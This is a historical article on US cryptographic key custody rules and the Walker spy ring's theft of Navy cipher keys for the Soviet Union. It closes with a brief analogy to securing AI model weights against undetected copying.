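# Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys, the Walker spy ring, and what the case means for protecting AI model weights

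## What is a cryptographic key, and why would a spy want one?

Two-person integrity is a US rule that Top Secret cryptographic keys must be stored and handled so that no one is ever alone with one. The rule is part of communications security (COMSEC), the protection of official messages from interception, which covers cipher machines, their keys and the procedures for using both. The most notorious COMSEC spy was John Walker, a US Navy man who began selling keys to the Soviet Union in December 1967 and later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The ring operated until its members were arrested in 1985. Two-person integrity seems to have become general for keys only after that, so the case is mainly evidence of why anyone would want such a rule. The case has drawn new interest because companies that build advanced AI models now hold similar secrets.

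### The machine and its key

A cipher machine turns readable text into text that looks random, and a matching machine at the other end turns it back. The operator sets up the machine according to a secret key, and that set-up controls what the machine does to each letter. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for new staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), Boak (1973) said that keys "absolutely determine" the encryption process. Sender and receiver must therefore hold the same key, so the NSA always produced at least two copies of each. These secret settings are called keying material, whether they come on paper, card or tape or in electronic form.

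The KL-7, a cipher machine that American and NATO forces used from the 1950s, shows how the machine and the key did different jobs. The machine encrypted text with a drum of eight wired wheels, or rotors. Each keystroke sent a current through the wiring and then turned some of the rotors, so the next letter took a different path. Crypto Museum's *TSEC/KL-7* describes a more secure mode of use with a box of twelve rotors, one of which always sat in the fourth position. The operator filled the other seven positions from the remaining eleven rotors, in the order set by the day's key. An enemy who had the machine but not the key would have to find the right arrangement among 1,663,200, not counting the settings of the adjustable ring on each rotor.

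Designers assume that the enemy has a copy of the cipher machine. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' law, after a nineteenth-century writer on ciphers, and Boak gave a practical reason for following it. The NSA expected a machine to stay useful for 15 to 20 years. In that time units get overrun, aircraft crash in hostile territory and people defect, and nobody could afford to replace 25,000 KL-7s whenever one went missing. The NSA therefore built machines whose loss would expose no message, past or future, as long as the keys stayed safe.

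North Korean forces seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. Aboard were two KW-7s, electronic machines that encrypted teleprinter messages. The crew thought they had wrecked one beyond repair, but doubted that smashing the other's circuit boards against a wall had done much harm. According to Crypto Museum's *KW-7*, the US Navy's damage assessment of February 1969 assumed that the North Koreans had got the second machine working and had shared what they learned with the Soviet Union. The Navy still did not consider this a communications security (COMSEC) problem, because the machine cannot decrypt messages without keys. That was correct, but the Navy wrongly assumed that the Soviets had no keys, when Walker had been supplying them with KW-7 keys for a year.

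The NSA still kept its machines under guard, although its customers complained about the cost of vaults and guards. Boak gave them several reasons. A machine can develop a fault that weakens the cipher before anyone notices, and an operator's mistake may be harmless only while the eavesdropper does not understand the equipment. A stolen key is also of little use to an analyst who does not know the machine that uses it. A foreign service therefore wants both the design and the keys. It needs the design once, with an update when the design changes, but it needs a continuing supply of keys for as long as it wants to read the messages.

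### A month of keys, and one day's entry

The Navy relied heavily on the KW-7 for traffic between ships and shore, and the NSA had some 38,000 built. The machine had a plugboard with thirty short, numbered cables. The lower end of each cable had a fixed position, and the upper end plugged into one of thirty numbered sockets. The key was the pattern of connections. Thirty cables can go into thirty sockets in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, which is far too many to try.

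The day's key therefore consisted of thirty numbers, each giving the socket for one cable. A key list was a printed sheet that gave the settings for each day of a period, usually a month. The layout and figures below are invented, but they show the information that a KW-7 list had to contain.

| Day | Cable 1 | Cable 2 | Cable 3 | Cable 4 | … | Cable 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 17 | 4 | 29 | 11 | … | 8 |
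| 15 | 22 | 9 | 1 | 30 | … | 13 |
| 16 | 6 | 27 | 15 | 3 | … | 19 |

On the 15th the operator took the machine out of service, opened the door, ran cable 1 to socket 22, cable 2 to socket 9 and so on down the row, and then had to get the door shut over the tangled cables. Operators called the job basket weaving. It took several minutes, or longer if someone made a mistake, since one wrong connection prevented the two ends from communicating. A later version had a removable plug-block, so an operator could wire the next day's key in advance and swap the blocks in seconds at midnight. Between 1977 and 1979 the NSA added a version that read the key from a punched card marked with its date, which eliminated wiring errors.

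Once operators had set the day's key, they did not touch the plugboard again until the next change. Before each message, the sender held down a button for a few seconds while the machine sent out random characters, which gave the message its own starting point. Many stations could therefore share one daily setting without weakening it, but sharing also multiplied the copies of the secret. KL-7 networks, which shared keys in the same way, ranged from 2 holders to 2,188. A spy needed access to only one holder's copy to expose the whole network's traffic. The NSA limited the damage through "compartmentation", issuing each key only to units that had to talk to one another, so that a key lost in the Pacific would not expose an army's messages in Europe.

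Some keys came on punched cards or tape instead of lists. The KW-26, which served busy fixed links, took a punched card each day and cut it in half when the operator tried to remove it. This kept anyone from using a card twice, but it didn't stop a spy from copying the card beforehand. Older systems used one-time tape, a roll of random characters as long as the messages it protected. A single roll held 100,000 characters and lasted about 166 minutes at 100 words a minute. Machines that generated their own stream of key from a short daily setting removed the need for truckloads of tape, but they also gave a spy much less to copy. A spy had to copy a whole roll of tape to read less than three hours of traffic, while a full month of KW-7 keys came to 930 numbers at most.

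### How long a key lasts

The cryptoperiod is the time for which one key is in use before the next replaces it. The *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2006), the official vocabulary of the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), gives nearly the same definition and calls the replacement supersession. Once a key is superseded, its holders must destroy it. The list that carries the keys has a separate lifetime, which NIST calls the *effective period*, the time for which a whole edition of several keys stays in force. If the key changes daily and each list covers a month, a thief who copies one sheet gets the keys for about thirty cryptoperiods.

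Most American keys and codes lasted 24 hours in Boak's day, though a few codes changed every six hours and others stayed in force for three days or more. Frequent changes gave an enemy codebreaker less material under any one key and less time to work on it, and limited what a lost key could reveal.

When the NSA knew or suspected that a key had gone missing, it could replace the key early, which it called emergency supersession. In 1965 a courier aircraft crashed with about a ton of cryptographic material aboard. Boak judged that the loss cost considerable money and caused considerable confusion but did negligible harm to security, because the NSA never put the missing keys into use. Even a hijacked truckload would have been a similar nuisance. Boak thought only an undiscovered penetration of the places where the NSA produced or stored its key lists could approach catastrophe. A small theft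 could therefore do more harm than a very large known loss if nobody noticed it.

Losses were common enough to need a routine for handling them. Boak counted 325 incidents of loss or unauthorised viewing in the 1972 fiscal year. That count can include only incidents that somebody noticed.

### Past, present and future keys

An intelligence service can record another country's encrypted radio messages and decrypt them later if it obtains the key for the day they were sent and knows how the machine works. A key that is no longer in use still protects every old message sent under it, so its holders must destroy it. After a theft, the NSA could withdraw the next week's key, but it could not protect messages that a foreign service had already recorded under stolen keys.

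How much this matters depends on which messages were recorded and how long their contents stay useful. Boak described a Soviet interception effort with more people than the American and British efforts combined, working from ground stations, ships, aircraft and satellites, though even an effort of that size had to choose its targets. Some of what it recorded would have been worthless within the hour. An artillery spotter's request for fire, for example, no longer needs to be secret once the shells have landed. Other messages describe war plans, the weaknesses of a weapon or the habits of a fleet, and remain useful for years. Boak put the worth of a few Top Secret messages as close to infinite.

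A future key is more useful to an enemy because it lets them read messages as they are sent. An eavesdropper with a working machine sets it to the day's key, just as the intended recipient does, and learns of an order at about the same time. Boak thought timeliness was the most important quality of intercepted messages, ahead of accuracy and authenticity. Units had to receive the printed key list before the month began, so on the 3rd a clerk with access to it could copy the key for the 28th.

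The value of reading messages in time to act on them is hard to measure, but Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, the second volume of the lectures, described a case from Vietnam. By late 1966, only about half of the American reconnaissance drones sent from the South over the North were coming back. Investigators found that the launch and recovery bases were discussing routes and times over a voice link, sometimes a week or more ahead, in a weak code that the North Vietnamese might well have been breaking. The Americans replaced the code with a pair of KW-26 encryption machines, and losses dropped sharply from the next day. Losses rose again some months later, apparently because the enemy had learned to recognise the call signs of the aircraft that launched the drones, and fell once more after further changes. Boak conceded that better drones and more radar jamming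 also helped. A stolen future key would have given the North Vietnamese the same advance notice, though no key was stolen in this case.

Accounts of the Walker ring disagree about whether the Soviet Union had current keys. Some say it did and could warn North Vietnam of bomber raids. Others, as Crypto Museum notes, say Walker delivered only keys that were at least two months old, which should already have been destroyed.

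### Theft by copying

A thief can steal the keys on a list by photographing it and leaving the original in the safe. The next count would reveal a stolen rifle, and an investigation could begin, but the photographed list passes any count because it still has the same number on its cover and the same thirty-one rows inside. The rightful holders go on using it, and their machines work exactly as before, since a key works equally well however many people know it.

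The copied list was much worse than the crashed aircraft because emergency supersession, though a good remedy, works only when someone knows that keys have been compromised. Counting and signing for keys could reveal a missing sheet, but could not directly reveal an extra copy. A custodian who has photographed the list no longer needs the original, so he can return it, or destroy it on schedule and record the destruction truthfully.

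Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, share this property. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. The originals stay in place, and the company that trained the model can go on using it without noticing any difference.

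## How was a key tracked from printing to destruction?

The United States tracked its keys through the COMSEC Material Control System, a network of central offices, depots and unit accounts. Each unit that held keys had an account, and a custodian was responsible for everything in it. A central office of record kept a separate list of what each account should hold. Because the keys were in safes on ships and bases, the method depended on comparing the central list with the custodian's records and the contents of his safe. This method, called custody accounting, tracks each numbered item through receipts, inventories and destruction records.

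The rules changed over the years. The U.S. Navy's *Radioman 3 & 2* (1971), a training manual for the enlisted men who ran ships' radio rooms, dates from the period of the Walker ring. It covers receipts, page checks and counts, but leaves the routine destruction of keys to a separate publication. The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) describes the steps in much more detail, but it applied to government contractors, not ships, and appeared nearly three years after the arrests. The basic steps were the same in 1971, but many of the details may have differed.

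### The Navy's own system

In 1971 the Navy ran its own branch, the Registered Publication System, which distributed all cryptographic publications and some tactical ones. Each ship had a custodian who drew, stored, corrected, issued and destroyed these publications and answered for them to the commanding officer. This was a separate job on large ships, but on a small ship a communication officer with no officers to assist him also did the custodian's work.

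*CMS Procedures*, an undated training sheet from Surface Warfare Officers School Command that seems to be from the 1990s, describes the system's successor. A Navy director kept the central record for the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Coast Guard and the Military Sealift Command, and ran two offices that shipped the material. Smaller units such as aircraft squadrons could draw keys from a parent account. By then every custodian had at least one alternate, who shared the responsibility equally and took over when the custodian was absent.

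The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) keeps this structure but calls the custodian an account manager and the central office the Naval Communications Security Material System. That office also writes the Navy's rules, evaluates reported losses and makes the final decision on waivers. Much of the keying material is now electronic, and a local computer can generate it, account for it and record its destruction.

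### From the printer to the custodian's safe

Suppose the NSA produces a Top Secret key list for one radio network to use in July. Each copy has a short title that identifies the series, an edition that identifies the printing, and an accounting number that identifies the copy. An invented example in the Navy's style is USKAK 7001, edition G, number 18, where USKAK is the prefix for an American key list. Every station on the network holds edition G, but only one account holds number 18.

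The list travelled by military courier. Under the 1988 rules, anyone at a company who might accept the package first had to complete an authorisation record with the courier service. The person who signed for the package checked it for tampering and passed it unopened to the custodian. For a Top Secret key, two people had to inspect the protective packaging and lock the key away together. This requirement seems to have become general only after 1985.

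The custodian then compared the contents with the transfer report, a form that listed each item by short title and number. If a number was wrong or an item was missing, he told the sender and the central office and corrected the form to show what had arrived. If he and the sender could not explain the difference, he reported a possible compromise. Otherwise he signed the form and sent a copy to the central office, which then had a signature for number 18.

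He also added a card for the list to his register. The card showed the list's short title, edition, number and classification, the date of receipt and the account that had sent it. He recorded any later issue to a user on the back. When the list left the account, he noted the date and reason on the card and moved it to an inactive section. A large account could keep its register on a computer, but the Department of Defense warned that an unauthorised person might then alter or erase an entry without the custodian noticing immediately.

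Custodians checked most publications for missing pages on receipt. By 1988 they could not do this with key lists that came sealed in clear plastic, because the seal had to stay on until 72 hours before the list took effect. The custodian therefore signed for a list without knowing whether it was complete, but nobody could read it during its weeks in the safe without leaving a broken seal. If a list took effect on 1 July, the custodian could open it from 28 June. He then checked the pages, and from that moment anyone holding the list could read all thirty-one days of settings.

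### The accounting codes

Each item also has an accounting code, assigned by the agency that produced it. The code sets the minimum tracking required, in particular whether the central office tracks the item until it is destroyed or only until it arrives.

| Code | Contractor rules, 1988 | Navy rules, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Central office tracks each item by number throughout | Same |
| 2 | Central office tracks the quantity throughout | Same |
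| 3 | Central office gets the first receipt; the unit then tracks each item by number | No longer on the Navy's list |
| 4 | Central office gets the first receipt; the service or agency then sets its own rules | Central office gets the first receipt; the unit then tracks the quantity |
| 6 | Not yet in the list | Central office tracks an electronic key throughout |
| 7 | Not yet in the list | The facility that generated an electronic key tracks it locally |

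Counting copies by number catches errors that cancel out in a count by quantity. If an account loses copy 18 of a list but holds a stray copy 23, the total is still correct, but a check of the numbers shows that 18 is missing and 23 should not be there.

A key's accounting code does not depend on its classification. Top Secret status governs storage and access, and the Surface Warfare Officers School Command noted that a Top Secret item might carry either code 1 or code 3. The Navy gave keys code 3 when tactical or operational need required decentralised accounting. The central office then knew that a list had reached the ship but kept no continuing record of it, so only people on board could discover a later discrepancy.

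### Issue to the watch

Users signed a hand receipt when the custodian gave them the list. In 1988, before issuing an item, he had to confirm that the person was cleared for it, needed it for the job, had a safe to keep it in and would use it personally. A clerk could not sign for someone else. The user also had to know not to remove pages or copy any part of the document. If someone in another office needed the list, the user had to return it to the custodian to be reissued. Users who needed only one day's settings each signed and dated a column inside the front cover.

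A radio room works around the clock, so the list passed from one watch to the next. The 1971 manual has a log for this, with a row for each publication and a column for each change of watch. The outgoing and incoming supervisors looked at every item together, and the incoming supervisor signed to certify that he had seen them all and now had custody. The U.S. Navy told its radiomen never to sign for something they had not seen. Watches at shore stations lasted about eight hours, so if supervisors did this properly, they would notice the same day if a list disappeared from the radio room.

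Lists for later months stayed with the custodian. Under the 1988 rules, only he, his alternates and the facility's security officer could open the container, although shift supervisors in operational areas could have access to the next edition. In 1971 the Navy changed the combinations of safes holding cryptographic material at least every six months, twice as often as for other classified material, and whenever someone who knew a combination left. These rules kept unauthorized people out of the safe but did not protect against the custodian, who had the longest access to the most valuable lists.

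### Destruction and its witness

At the end of July the list was superseded, and the custodian had to destroy it, or in the words of the Surface Warfare Officers School Command, it had to be "immediately destroyed". The U.S. Navy now sets time limits for destruction, and for some keys it also sets a deadline for recording it. An account manager who loads the keys that start up the Navy's key-management computer must record them as destroyed by the fifth day of the following month, and must document a lapse if he misses that date. The deadlines matter because each extra day in the safe gives someone another chance to take or copy the list.

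In 1971 burning was the usual method of destruction. The men on a burn detail tore bound publications apart, crumpled the pages and fed them into the fire a few at a time. They watched until everything had burned, then broke up the ashes and scattered them. Most ships also had shredders by then.

The 1971 manual's sample plan for a ship in danger of capture calls for destroying keys already in use before reserve keys for future months, presumably because the NSA could still replace the reserve keys. The Navy considered only the destruction itself more important than telling higher authority exactly what had been destroyed.

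In a routine destruction, the custodian listed the item by number on a destruction report that carried signatures. If the key list carried code 1, the central office could then remove number 18 from the account. The 1988 rules define a witness as a cleared and designated person, other than the custodian, who watches an inventory or a destruction. The 1971 manual does not reproduce the witness rule for keys, but its form for destroying a month's file of radio broadcasts has one line for the person who authorised the destruction and another for a witness, so a second signature was a familiar practice.

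A witness's signature for a destruction is harder to check than a custodian's receipt. After a custodian signs for a package, someone else can still count the list. Burning leaves only ash, and nobody can tell from it whether number 18 was destroyed, so the record depends on the witness having watched the right pages burn.

### Inventories and audits

In 1971, someone had to physically see every Top Secret document at least once a year or find written proof of what had happened to it. For two years after a document was destroyed, units kept its chain of receipts and a list of everyone who had knowledge of it.

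The 1988 rules required a count every six months. The central office sent the custodian a printed list of every item with code 1 or 2 that it believed the account held, which made it harder for him to decide for himself what the account should contain. The custodian and a witness checked each item in the safe, and the material out on hand receipt, against the list. They could not erase anything. If the list was out of date, the custodian crossed out the line in ink and cited the transfer or destruction report that explained the change. Both signed the form, which had to be returned within ten working days. If the central office found a discrepancy, the custodian had 48 hours to take corrective action.

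Each change of custodian required another full count, which the outgoing custodian signed as witness. The new custodian then had thirty days to page-check everything that was not sealed. The central office, the contracting officer or the facility's security officer could also order a special inventory if they suspected a loss or if an account often departed from the procedures.

Auditors from the central office examined company accounts periodically, with or without notice, and carried out the inventory jointly with the custodian. In the 1990s every Navy account had an unannounced formal inspection every 24 months and a training visit every 18 months. The training team discussed its findings only with the command. An auditor could check whether the records were complete and signed, and whether the contents of the safe matched the books.

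### The arithmetic, and what it cannot see

All of these records serve a simple identity:

**received − transferred − destroyed = on hand**

The left side comes from paperwork, and the right side comes from looking in the safe. "Received" includes anything that turned up without paperwork, because the custodian had to file a possession report for it. For an item with code 1, the identity also applies to each number, so an account that received number 18 has sent it on, destroyed it or still has it.

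For example, a ship's account might open on 1 January and serve four radio networks, holding the current month's list and the next two for each. The first delivery brings 12 lists, and each month from January to June brings four more. The custodian and a witness destroy four lists at the end of each month. During the spring, the account also receives two lists meant for another ship and transfers them. By the morning of 2 July, it has received 12 + 24 + 2 = 38 lists, transferred 2 and destroyed 24, so the safe should hold 12, four each for July, August and September.

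On 29 June, the custodian could open one of the July lists for its page check, photograph every page and put it back. A cruder theft would be to take the list itself.

| On 2 July | No theft | One list photographed | One list taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Transferred | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Destroyed | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Should be on hand | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Seen in the safe | 12 | 12 | 11 |
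| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists a spy can read | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column matches the first until the last row, which no custodian or central office can fill in. A witness beside the custodian, an unannounced auditor and a central office reconciling every line would all correctly report that nothing was missing. By 1 August, after July's delivery and July's destruction, the account has received 42 lists, transferred 2 and destroyed 28, and again holds 12. The stolen July list has been destroyed in front of a witness, and the central office has closed its record.

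Counting more often, even at every change of watch instead of once a year, would not reveal that someone had photographed a key, because the count is checked against receipts, transfers and destructions, and a photograph is none of these. The rules did cover copies made openly. In 1971, anyone who reproduced a Top Secret document had to number the new copies and record them at once with the ship's Top Secret control officer. In 1988, a company that reproduced certain controlled documents had to file a possession report. These rules brought copies into the accounts but relied on the copier to declare them.

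Accounting does catch many problems. If a list never arrives, the central office does not get a signed receipt. A missing list shows up at the next count, and a missing page at the next page check. Torn packaging or a broken seal shows that someone has opened a parcel, and a list still on the books after its month ends suggests that it was not destroyed on time. These are the losses that emergency supersession can deal with, though some are noticed much sooner than others. A list missing from the watch log should be noticed within hours, but one missing from the custodian's safe might not be noticed until the next inventory.

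The records can miss more than copying. If the custodian keeps a superseded list and reports it destroyed, the records show one more list destroyed and one fewer that should be on hand, so they still balance. The witness is there to prevent this, but a witness who signs without watching provides no protection. The custodian can also take a list out of the safe and return it before anyone counts.

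Packaging was the only physical obstacle to copying a key. Under the 1988 rules, protective packaging was meant partly to "inhibit viewing or copying" before use. By then some keys came on tape inside a plastic canister, and the user was not to pull out more settings than he needed. The canister hid the later days' settings, whereas a key list showed the whole month once the custodian had cut open its plastic packaging. In either case the protection ended when the operator took out the key to use it.

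## What did the Walker ring sell, and what did the Soviet Union gain?

John Walker's jobs in Navy communications made him one of the people trusted under the accounting system, with lawful access to keys from the start of his spying until he retired in July 1976. After that he sold material that others took for him. Keys were the most valuable things the ring sold, but it also sold machine manuals, war plans and many ordinary Navy documents.

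### The list he took to the embassy

*Spy Ring*, a New York Times Magazine investigation (Blum, 1986), reports that Walker joined the Navy at eighteen after a judge in Scranton, Pennsylvania, let him enlist instead of sentencing him for burglary. By 1967 he was a warrant officer and stood watch at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. He also owned a struggling bar in South Carolina and needed money.

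According to Naval History's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), Walker photocopied a document at the headquarters in October 1967 and put the copy in his pocket. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and asked for the security staff. His papers included a list of the following month's settings for the KL-47, a rotor cipher machine. Boris Solomatin, who ran the KGB's station in the embassy, compared the list's markings and layout with those of NSA papers he already had from another spy, and concluded that it was genuine. He then broke with KGB practice by meeting Walker alone for two hours, and gave him cash, a few thousand dollars according to Naval History and $1,000 according to Blum.

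The list also helped persuade Solomatin that Walker was not a trap. Years later, in Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, he said he knew of no intelligence service that had ever given a double agent a sample of cipher material to hand over, because even a false sample was too great a risk.

Sources disagree about when this happened. Solomatin, who kept no diary, said it was October 1967, a date he could never forget. Naval History reports that Walker and Oleg Kalugin, Solomatin's deputy for political intelligence, gave the same month. But Walker had earlier claimed that he could not remember, so he may have taken the date from Solomatin. Other accounts give December 1967 or simply 1968, and a 1989 account by Navy investigators, reproduced in NCISA History (2019), gives late 1968. October 1967 has the best support because it comes from the man who received the list. The date matters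 because North Korea captured the *Pueblo* in January 1968. If Walker started in late 1968, the Soviets would have had a captured machine for months before they had his keys.

Writers on the case also differ on the machine's name. Some call it the KL-7 and others the KL-47, a naval version of the KL-7, but they are probably describing the same leak. Naval History describes a machine with seven rotors, which fits the KL-7's seven changeable positions, though it wrongly dates the design to the Second World War.

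Kalugin managed the case and spent weeks driving around Washington to find places for dead drops, hidden spots where one person leaves a package for another to collect without meeting. Within a month of the embassy visit, Walker handed over a larger pile of documents outside a department store in northern Virginia. He did not meet a Soviet officer again for about ten years. The plan allowed two drops a year, and Walker said the KGB never asked for more.

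### The KW-7 list and the *Pueblo*

In early January 1968 Walker delivered a KW-7 list, and later that month North Korea seized the *Pueblo* with its two KW-7s. According to the historian Mitchell Lerner's account, cited in Naval History, an aircraft left North Korea for Moscow within two days with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. The KGB also sent specialists to the port of Wonsan, where the North Koreans had taken the *Pueblo*, and American intelligence detected a huge fax transmission to Moscow, presumably of manuals for the cipher equipment.

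*American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), an internal NSA history written for the agency's staff and since declassified in stages, reaches a similar conclusion. The fuller version released later finds no direct evidence of what happened to the machine, but "ample indirect evidence" that it went to a research centre south of Moscow. Technicians there could presumably run recorded messages through it once Walker's keys arrived. The closeness of the dates does not show that Moscow arranged the seizure.

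The Soviets had other ways to learn how American machines worked. A 1989 U.S. Naval Institute article mentions defectors from the NSA, about thirty machines lost in Vietnam, and Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer who began selling machine details in 1963. The military services accepted these losses because they believed the keys were safe.

Solomatin said that the *Pueblo* machine was unimportant because Walker and his friend Jerry Whitworth had supplied technical drawings from which the KGB could build a KW-7. He is a weak witness on this point because he said himself that a different directorate handled ciphers, and he based the claim on the interviewer's own book about the case. The ring did sell technical manuals, but Solomatin's remark does not show when the Soviets got the KW-7 drawings or whether they built anything from them.

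### From post to post

At Norfolk, Walker's status as an armed forces courier gave him an official reason to carry classified papers out of the building. He took documents to his room in the bachelor officers' quarters and photographed them with a Minox, a miniature camera from the KGB. The KGB also gave him an electronic device that read the wiring inside the KL-47's rotors, so he did not have to steal a rotor. An eavesdropper needed that wiring as well as the daily key.

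Keys suited this method of theft because they took up little room. Walker saw hundreds of messages during a watch, and he estimated that photographing 20 of them each time would use more than 100 rolls of film in six months. At first, everything he left at a drop had to fit inside a soda can. A month's key list took only a frame or two of film, and the Soviets could use it to decrypt far more messages than Walker could have photographed.

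Walker, and later Whitworth, usually copied a key after it expired. Johnson writes that the person responsible for an expired key had 72 hours to destroy it, and that the two men copied it first. They generally kept the copies for months, until the next drop.

By October 1970, Walker had moved to San Diego to help run a school for Navy radiomen. He now had less access to Top Secret papers and relied on a classified library, so he had to carry material past several Marine checkpoints. His security clearance also needed renewing, so he forged the renewal papers with a rubber stamp he had ordered from a local shop.

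His next post, on the supply ship *Niagara Falls*, gave him much more to sell. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, ships that supplied others at sea carried several months' worth of key lists because deployments were long. As the officer in charge of this material, Walker had access to keys for months ahead. Getting them to the KGB was harder. For one drop in 1972, he had to fly from Vietnam to the United States, visit his family as cover and rejoin the ship in Hong Kong.

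In the summer of 1974 John Walker returned to Norfolk, to the communications staff of the Atlantic Fleet's amphibious force, and finished his career as communications officer for its surface ships. He had decided he could do better as a manager, with other people copying the material and him carrying it.

### Jerry Whitworth

Whitworth was a Navy radioman who had worked under Walker in San Diego. In September 1974, at a restaurant there, Walker made him swear an oath of secrecy and offered him $2,000 to $4,000 a month for coding material and message traffic. According to Walker's testimony, which Blum reports, Walker suggested that the buyer was an ally such as Israel, a defence contractor or, at one point, the Mafia, and did not say it was the Soviet Union. Whitworth had been about to leave the Navy but re-enlisted that autumn.

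His first post as a spy was the communications base on Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, where he was in charge of cryptographic equipment. In June 1975 he wrote to Walker that he had made his "first dive", which prosecutors took to mean his first theft. He added that most of what he saw was "so dated".

*Whitworth Spy Trial to Open* (Marcus, 1986) lists Whitworth's later posts from the indictment: the aircraft carrier *Constellation*, the *Niagara Falls*, the naval telecommunications centre at Alameda in California, and the nuclear-powered carrier *Enterprise*. On the *Niagara Falls*, Whitworth held the same job Walker once had, and according to Naval History, this tour may have produced his best material. He passed his film to Walker at more than twenty meetings in California, Norfolk, Hong Kong and the Philippines. The Navy's investigators estimated that the two men met two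 to four times a year and that Whitworth brought 25 to 50 rolls each time.

When the *Niagara Falls* went into dry dock, the Navy moved Whitworth ashore to Alameda, where he found it harder to photograph documents unobserved. Walker bought a van, and the KGB repaid him for it. Whitworth parked it near the office and photographed documents inside it, so he never had to carry them farther than the car park.

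The KGB disapproved of Whitworth's recruitment, and a Soviet officer criticised Walker for it at a meeting in Casablanca in the summer of 1977. Walker agreed to attend yearly meetings in Vienna and to recruit nobody else, but he broke the second promise. The Vienna meetings followed precise written instructions. On 27 January 1979 Walker had to arrive at a kitchen shop at 6.15 p.m. with a camera bag on his left shoulder and a paper bag in his right hand, then walk a set route past shop windows for forty minutes until his contact appeared. He left with about $50,000 in cash.

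Whitworth became harder to manage. In late 1980 a team from the Naval Investigative Service visited Alameda on an unrelated rape case, which frightened him. Later he deliberately spoiled a batch of photographs, hoping the KGB would pay for them twice. He carried a foot-high stack of documents off the *Enterprise* before he retired in October 1983, intending to go on selling them.

### The son and the brother

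In 1979 Walker tried and failed to recruit his youngest daughter, Laura, then an Army communications specialist. In 1983 he recruited his son Michael, who had enlisted the previous December. Michael worked in an administrative office on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* and passed his father more than 1,500 documents, so many that he had no accurate count. They covered weapon systems, the control of nuclear weapons, contingency target lists and methods of identifying hostile ships and aircraft. He also included copies of the ship's newspaper.

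Michael's job gave him access to paper documents, and the accounts of what he took mention no keys. His method was also different. He took papers that the ship was about to destroy and hid them until he could deliver them. Investigators found about 15 pounds of them in a box behind an air-conditioning unit next to his bunk.

Walker's older brother Arthur, a retired Navy lieutenant commander who owed John money, worked as an engineer for a defence contractor in Virginia. He supplied two reports marked "confidential", the lowest level of classification, and they had the least military value of anything the ring stole. Naval History describes the material as repair records for certain warships and damage-control manuals for another.

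Some investigators suspected that the ring had more members. Walker's partner in his detective agency told Blum that Walker had sent her to befriend at least ten Navy officers and find out whether they could be blackmailed. The FBI also found a notebook in which Walker referred to his spies by letters, and it could not match the letter A with certainty to a known member. Walker said that A was another code for Whitworth. Naval History's account, 24 years later, names no other members.

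### How the ring ended

No count or audit exposed the ring. Barbara Walker, John's wife, found a grocery bag full of classified documents within a year of his first sale. John admitted what he was doing and took her along to a drop. She threatened several times to report him but told nobody in authority for more than fifteen years, even after they divorced.

Whitworth nearly exposed the ring first. In May 1984 he began writing to the FBI in San Francisco under the pseudonym RUS, offering to reveal a spy ring, and agents replied through personal ads in the Los Angeles Times. In August he backed out, writing that the chance of anyone discovering his past was "extremely remote" if he kept silent.

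Barbara telephoned the FBI on 17 November 1984, according to Crime Library. An agent interviewed her on 29 November and noted that she drank a large glass of vodka as they talked and could not properly explain why she had waited so long to call. He decided that her report deserved no follow-up, and the Boston office filed it. About a month later a supervisor noticed it during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. The Norfolk agents borrowed Walker's personnel file from the Navy and asked contacts at the NSA to interpret it. They answered that if Walker was a spy, the country had a serious problem, because he had had access to a huge number of keys and machines.

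The FBI tapped Walker's telephones and heard him mention an important meeting. On 19 May 1985 agents followed him for hours through the Maryland suburbs of Washington to a country road near Poolesville, where he left a package containing 127 classified documents from the *Nimitz* beside a utility pole. At 3.30 the next morning an agent posing as the desk clerk telephoned his motel room and told him that someone had hit his vehicle. When Walker came out, the FBI arrested him. Investigators arrested Michael two days later and Arthur soon afterwards, and Whitworth surrendered on 3 June.

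| Member | Payments | Verdict | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | Over $1 million | Pleaded guilty, October 1985 | Two life terms and ten years, concurrent |
| Jerry Whitworth | $332,000 to about $400,000 | Guilty at trial, July 1986 | 365 years and a $410,000 fine |
| Arthur Walker | Much smaller sums | Guilty at trial, August 1985 | Three concurrent life terms and a $250,000 fine |
| Michael Walker | Much smaller sums | Pleaded guilty, October 1985 | 25 years |

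The lower figure for Whitworth comes from the government's case, which dated his payments from February 1975 to April 1984. It averages about $3,000 a month, in the middle of the range Walker had promised him. Whitworth received the harshest sentence because he went to trial, where Walker testified against him in return for a lighter sentence for Michael. According to *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, the defence did not deny that he had passed on the information but argued that he thought it was going to a friendly country. The jury convicted him on twelve counts of espionage and tax offences. In an opinion by Judge Boochever, the appeal court found errors in the evidence but upheld both the conviction and the sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*.

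Michael left prison in February 2000, and John Walker died in August 2014.

### Which messages the keys opened

Johnson says the ring mainly supplied keys for the KW-7, but also for the KW-37, KL-47 and KG-13. Naval History's list of Whitworth's material is nearly the same, but it has the KWR-37 (the receiving half of the KW-37) rather than the whole KW-37, and the KG-14 rather than the KG-13. It also includes the KY-8, which protected voice radio, and information on the newest American secure telephone. Most of the systems were old, but the Navy still depended on them.

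According to the fuller NSA release, the Navy had divided its KW-7 traffic and fleet-wide KW-37 broadcasts into only two basic networks, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific, so a key list from one ship could expose messages across half the world. The NSA had recommended compartmentation to prevent this, and the Navy divided its networks further after the arrests.

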